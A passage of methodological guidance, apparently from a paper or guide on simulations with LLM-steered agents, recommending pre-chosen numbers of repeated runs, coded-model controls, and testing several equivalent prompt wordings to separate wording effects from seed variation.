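4. **Repeated runs.** Choose the number of runs from the expected spread, before looking at the results, and use one figure per run in the statistics. Include the coded model and a control with the same senses or the same faults as the LLM-steered agents.

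5. **Prompt variations.** Write several versions of the prompt that a reader would consider equivalent, including one with different line breaks, and keep the reply format the same. Put all of them through the single-decision test first, which for five versions of the ants' prompt takes 14,400 calls. Then run the full simulation with each and compare the spread between wordings with the spread between seeds. If one wording yields 85 units of food and another 40, an average over seeds for the first wording alone would describe that prompt and not LLM-steered ants in general. Repeating the comparison with a second model shows whether the same is true of GPT-4o.
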